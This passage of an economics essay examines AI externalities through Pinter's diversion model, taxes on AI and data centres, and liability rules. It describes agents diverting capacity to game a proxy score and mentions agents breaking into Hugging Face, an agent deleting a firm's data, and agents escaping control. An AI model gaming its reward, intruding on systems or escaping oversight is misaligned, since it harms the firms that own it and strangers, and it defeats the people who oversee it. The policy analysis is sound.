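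A shared risk weakens this restraint. Pinter assumes that total diversion raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of every firm's output. His example of agents harming other firms is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A disaster wipes out profits but not the proxy score, so useful work becomes less attractive to the agent as disaster becomes more likely.

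Expectations can then be self-fulfilling. In the same example, where a disaster would destroy 99% of output, the economy can settle with agents diverting about 3% of capacity and a roughly 14% chance of disaster, or with agents diverting about 87% and a roughly 99% chance.

An owner deciding how much AI to install accounts for diversion by her own agent but ignores her effect on wages and on the shared risk. When all owners expand, they bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages diversion. So in an economy with one sector, they install too much AI, as long as the feedback from risk isn't too strong. In one example, they install 1 unit when 0.86 would be best.

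An economy with two sectors can have too little AI in one of them. In Pinter's example, a final product needs both software and devices. Software agents divert 61% of their capacity from useful work, while device agents divert 0.25%. Adding AI to the device sector makes devices plentiful and software scarcer by comparison. The price of software then rises, and software agents move some of their capacity back to useful work. Total diversion falls slightly, and people are better off.

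A charge on AI capacity can therefore do harm if it falls on the wrong sector:

| Sector charged | Change in total diversion | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Software | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Devices | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| Both equally | −0.256 | +0.022 |

The figures are rates of change per unit of charge, starting from no charge. Charging the device sector lowers welfare because it shrinks that sector, whose agents do almost all the work their owners want, and pushes some investment into the other sector. This problem arises because the charge falls on capacity rather than on the diversion of capacity, which causes the harm. A carbon tax avoids it by falling directly on emissions.

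An equal charge on both sectors looks safer because it raised welfare in all 27 combinations of score weights that Pinter tried. The case for expanding the device sector disappears if customers can easily substitute one product for the other.

Owners can also pay for better checks, such as hidden tests that make the proxy score harder to earn. In the one-sector model, shifting a little money from new capacity to checks makes people better off. Adding checks without reducing capacity may not help them, because an increase in useful work raises wages, which encourages diversion again.

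All these numbers are illustrative. To find more realistic ones, Pinter asked four language models for plausible values and collected 12 sets of answers. Their central estimates imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. These are guesses by AI models about how AI agents behave, so they provide little evidence about real firms.

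### Proposals to tax AI

American politicians have proposed several taxes on AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists three purposes for such taxes, which are to discourage harm, to share AI's gains and costs more evenly, and to pay for oversight. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund, financed by technology companies, for workers, infrastructure and environmental damage. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

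Only the first purpose is Pigouvian. A one-time tax on shares may spread wealth, but it gives a company no reason to make its agents safer.

AI has no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, which does about the same harm whoever emits it. An agent might process as many tokens (the fragments of text that language models work with) to book a hotel room as to delete a company's database. Each practical tax base also has gaps. A tax on tokens sold to customers misses the training of new models, and a tax on rented computing encourages large companies to build their own data centres. Electricity and water are easy to meter, but companies can move to places with lower taxes.

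Faivre and Cen see taxes as a complement to other rules and think harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy are poorly suited to taxation. They also see practical advantages in taxes, since tax authorities already exist, companies know how to deal with them, and the US Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority. These advantages matter more when the aim is to raise money, because a government can do that without knowing how much harm each company causes.

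Data centres' emissions are the easiest AI externality to price because they are mostly ordinary emissions from power stations. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that generating electricity for data centres releases about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or roughly 0.5% of the world's fossil emissions. AI accounts for only part of this, but Faivre and Cen cite a forecast that data centres' electricity use will double between 2024 and 2030.

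The main objection to a special tax on these emissions is that data centres would pay for them twice. European power stations already need permits, so the price of their electricity includes a charge for carbon. A second charge would also do little for the climate, because other firms could use most of the permits it freed.

The objection doesn't apply where power stations pay nothing for carbon, as in much of the United States. Even there, a tax on data centres' electricity would be a poor substitute for a carbon price. Gas power emits about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so at $85 a tonne, a tax of $34 per megawatt-hour would cover the damage. But a data centre would pay the same $34 whether it ran on solar power, which has no emissions, or on coal, which does $85 of damage per megawatt-hour. The tax would also miss other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters.

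Faivre and Cen conclude that governments should tax only the environmental costs that no existing tax covers, and suggest taxing the pressure on local supplies of clean water. They also count higher electricity bills for data centres' neighbours as an externality, which is only partly right. If bills rise only because more customers want electricity, the effect is pecuniary. But utilities also build power lines and plants for expected demand and may spread the cost over all their customers, in which case residents pay for equipment that a data centre needed.

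Ohio deals with this through its electricity tariffs. For up to 12 years, large data centres there must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. This charges the companies that cause the cost without anyone having to decide which computing counts as AI.

### Liability

To set a tax, a regulator must estimate the harm in advance, whereas liability makes whoever caused the harm pay afterwards. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing €1 million of damage to strangers. If its owner must pay for any damage, the owner's expected cost is €100. A safeguard that halves the risk then saves €50 on average, so the owner will buy it if it costs €30. The regulator doesn't need to know the risk or the price of the safeguard.

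Under strict liability, the owner of an AI agent pays for the harm it causes even if she was careful. She therefore bears the full expected cost of using the agent and will use it only if it is worth more than that to her. A Pigouvian tax reduces output in the same way. Under a negligence rule, she pays only if she took too little care, so she has less reason to avoid a risky use altogether.

*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that strict or product liability clearly fits an AI system that works as a limited tool and causes harm through a defect. When a person and an agent plan something together over a long exchange, courts would first have to reconstruct who decided what. If no record of the exchange survives, strict liability compensates victims better.

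*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) goes further and considers strict criminal liability, modeled on the law on chemicals that leak into rivers, for developers whose agents escape their control and endanger society. The paper also raises the objection that developers may already be trying to prevent such escapes, and that people can still trick AI systems into ignoring their safeguards after more than twenty years of research. The threat of punishment can't make an unsolved technical problem solvable, but it could persuade a developer to delay releasing an agent it can't control.

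Liability suits many AI harms better than it suits climate change. A farmer can't trace a drought to one power station, but a company may have a complete log of the commands an AI agent used to delete its data. Deciding who should pay is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that harm can be difficult to trace to a particular design choice. When PocketOS lost its customers' bookings, for instance, a court could have considered the liability of the coding agent's maker, the model's developer, the hosting service or PocketOS itself.

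Liability also stops working when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. A developer worth $1 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger one. Compulsory insurance would help, because insurers could charge more for dangerous agents and insist on safeguards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurers can influence only harms for which developers are legally liable, and argues that insurance generally regulates better under no-fault rules. But no insurer could pay for a disaster that destroyed most of an economy's output. To reduce that risk, a government would have to restrict dangerous systems before their release.
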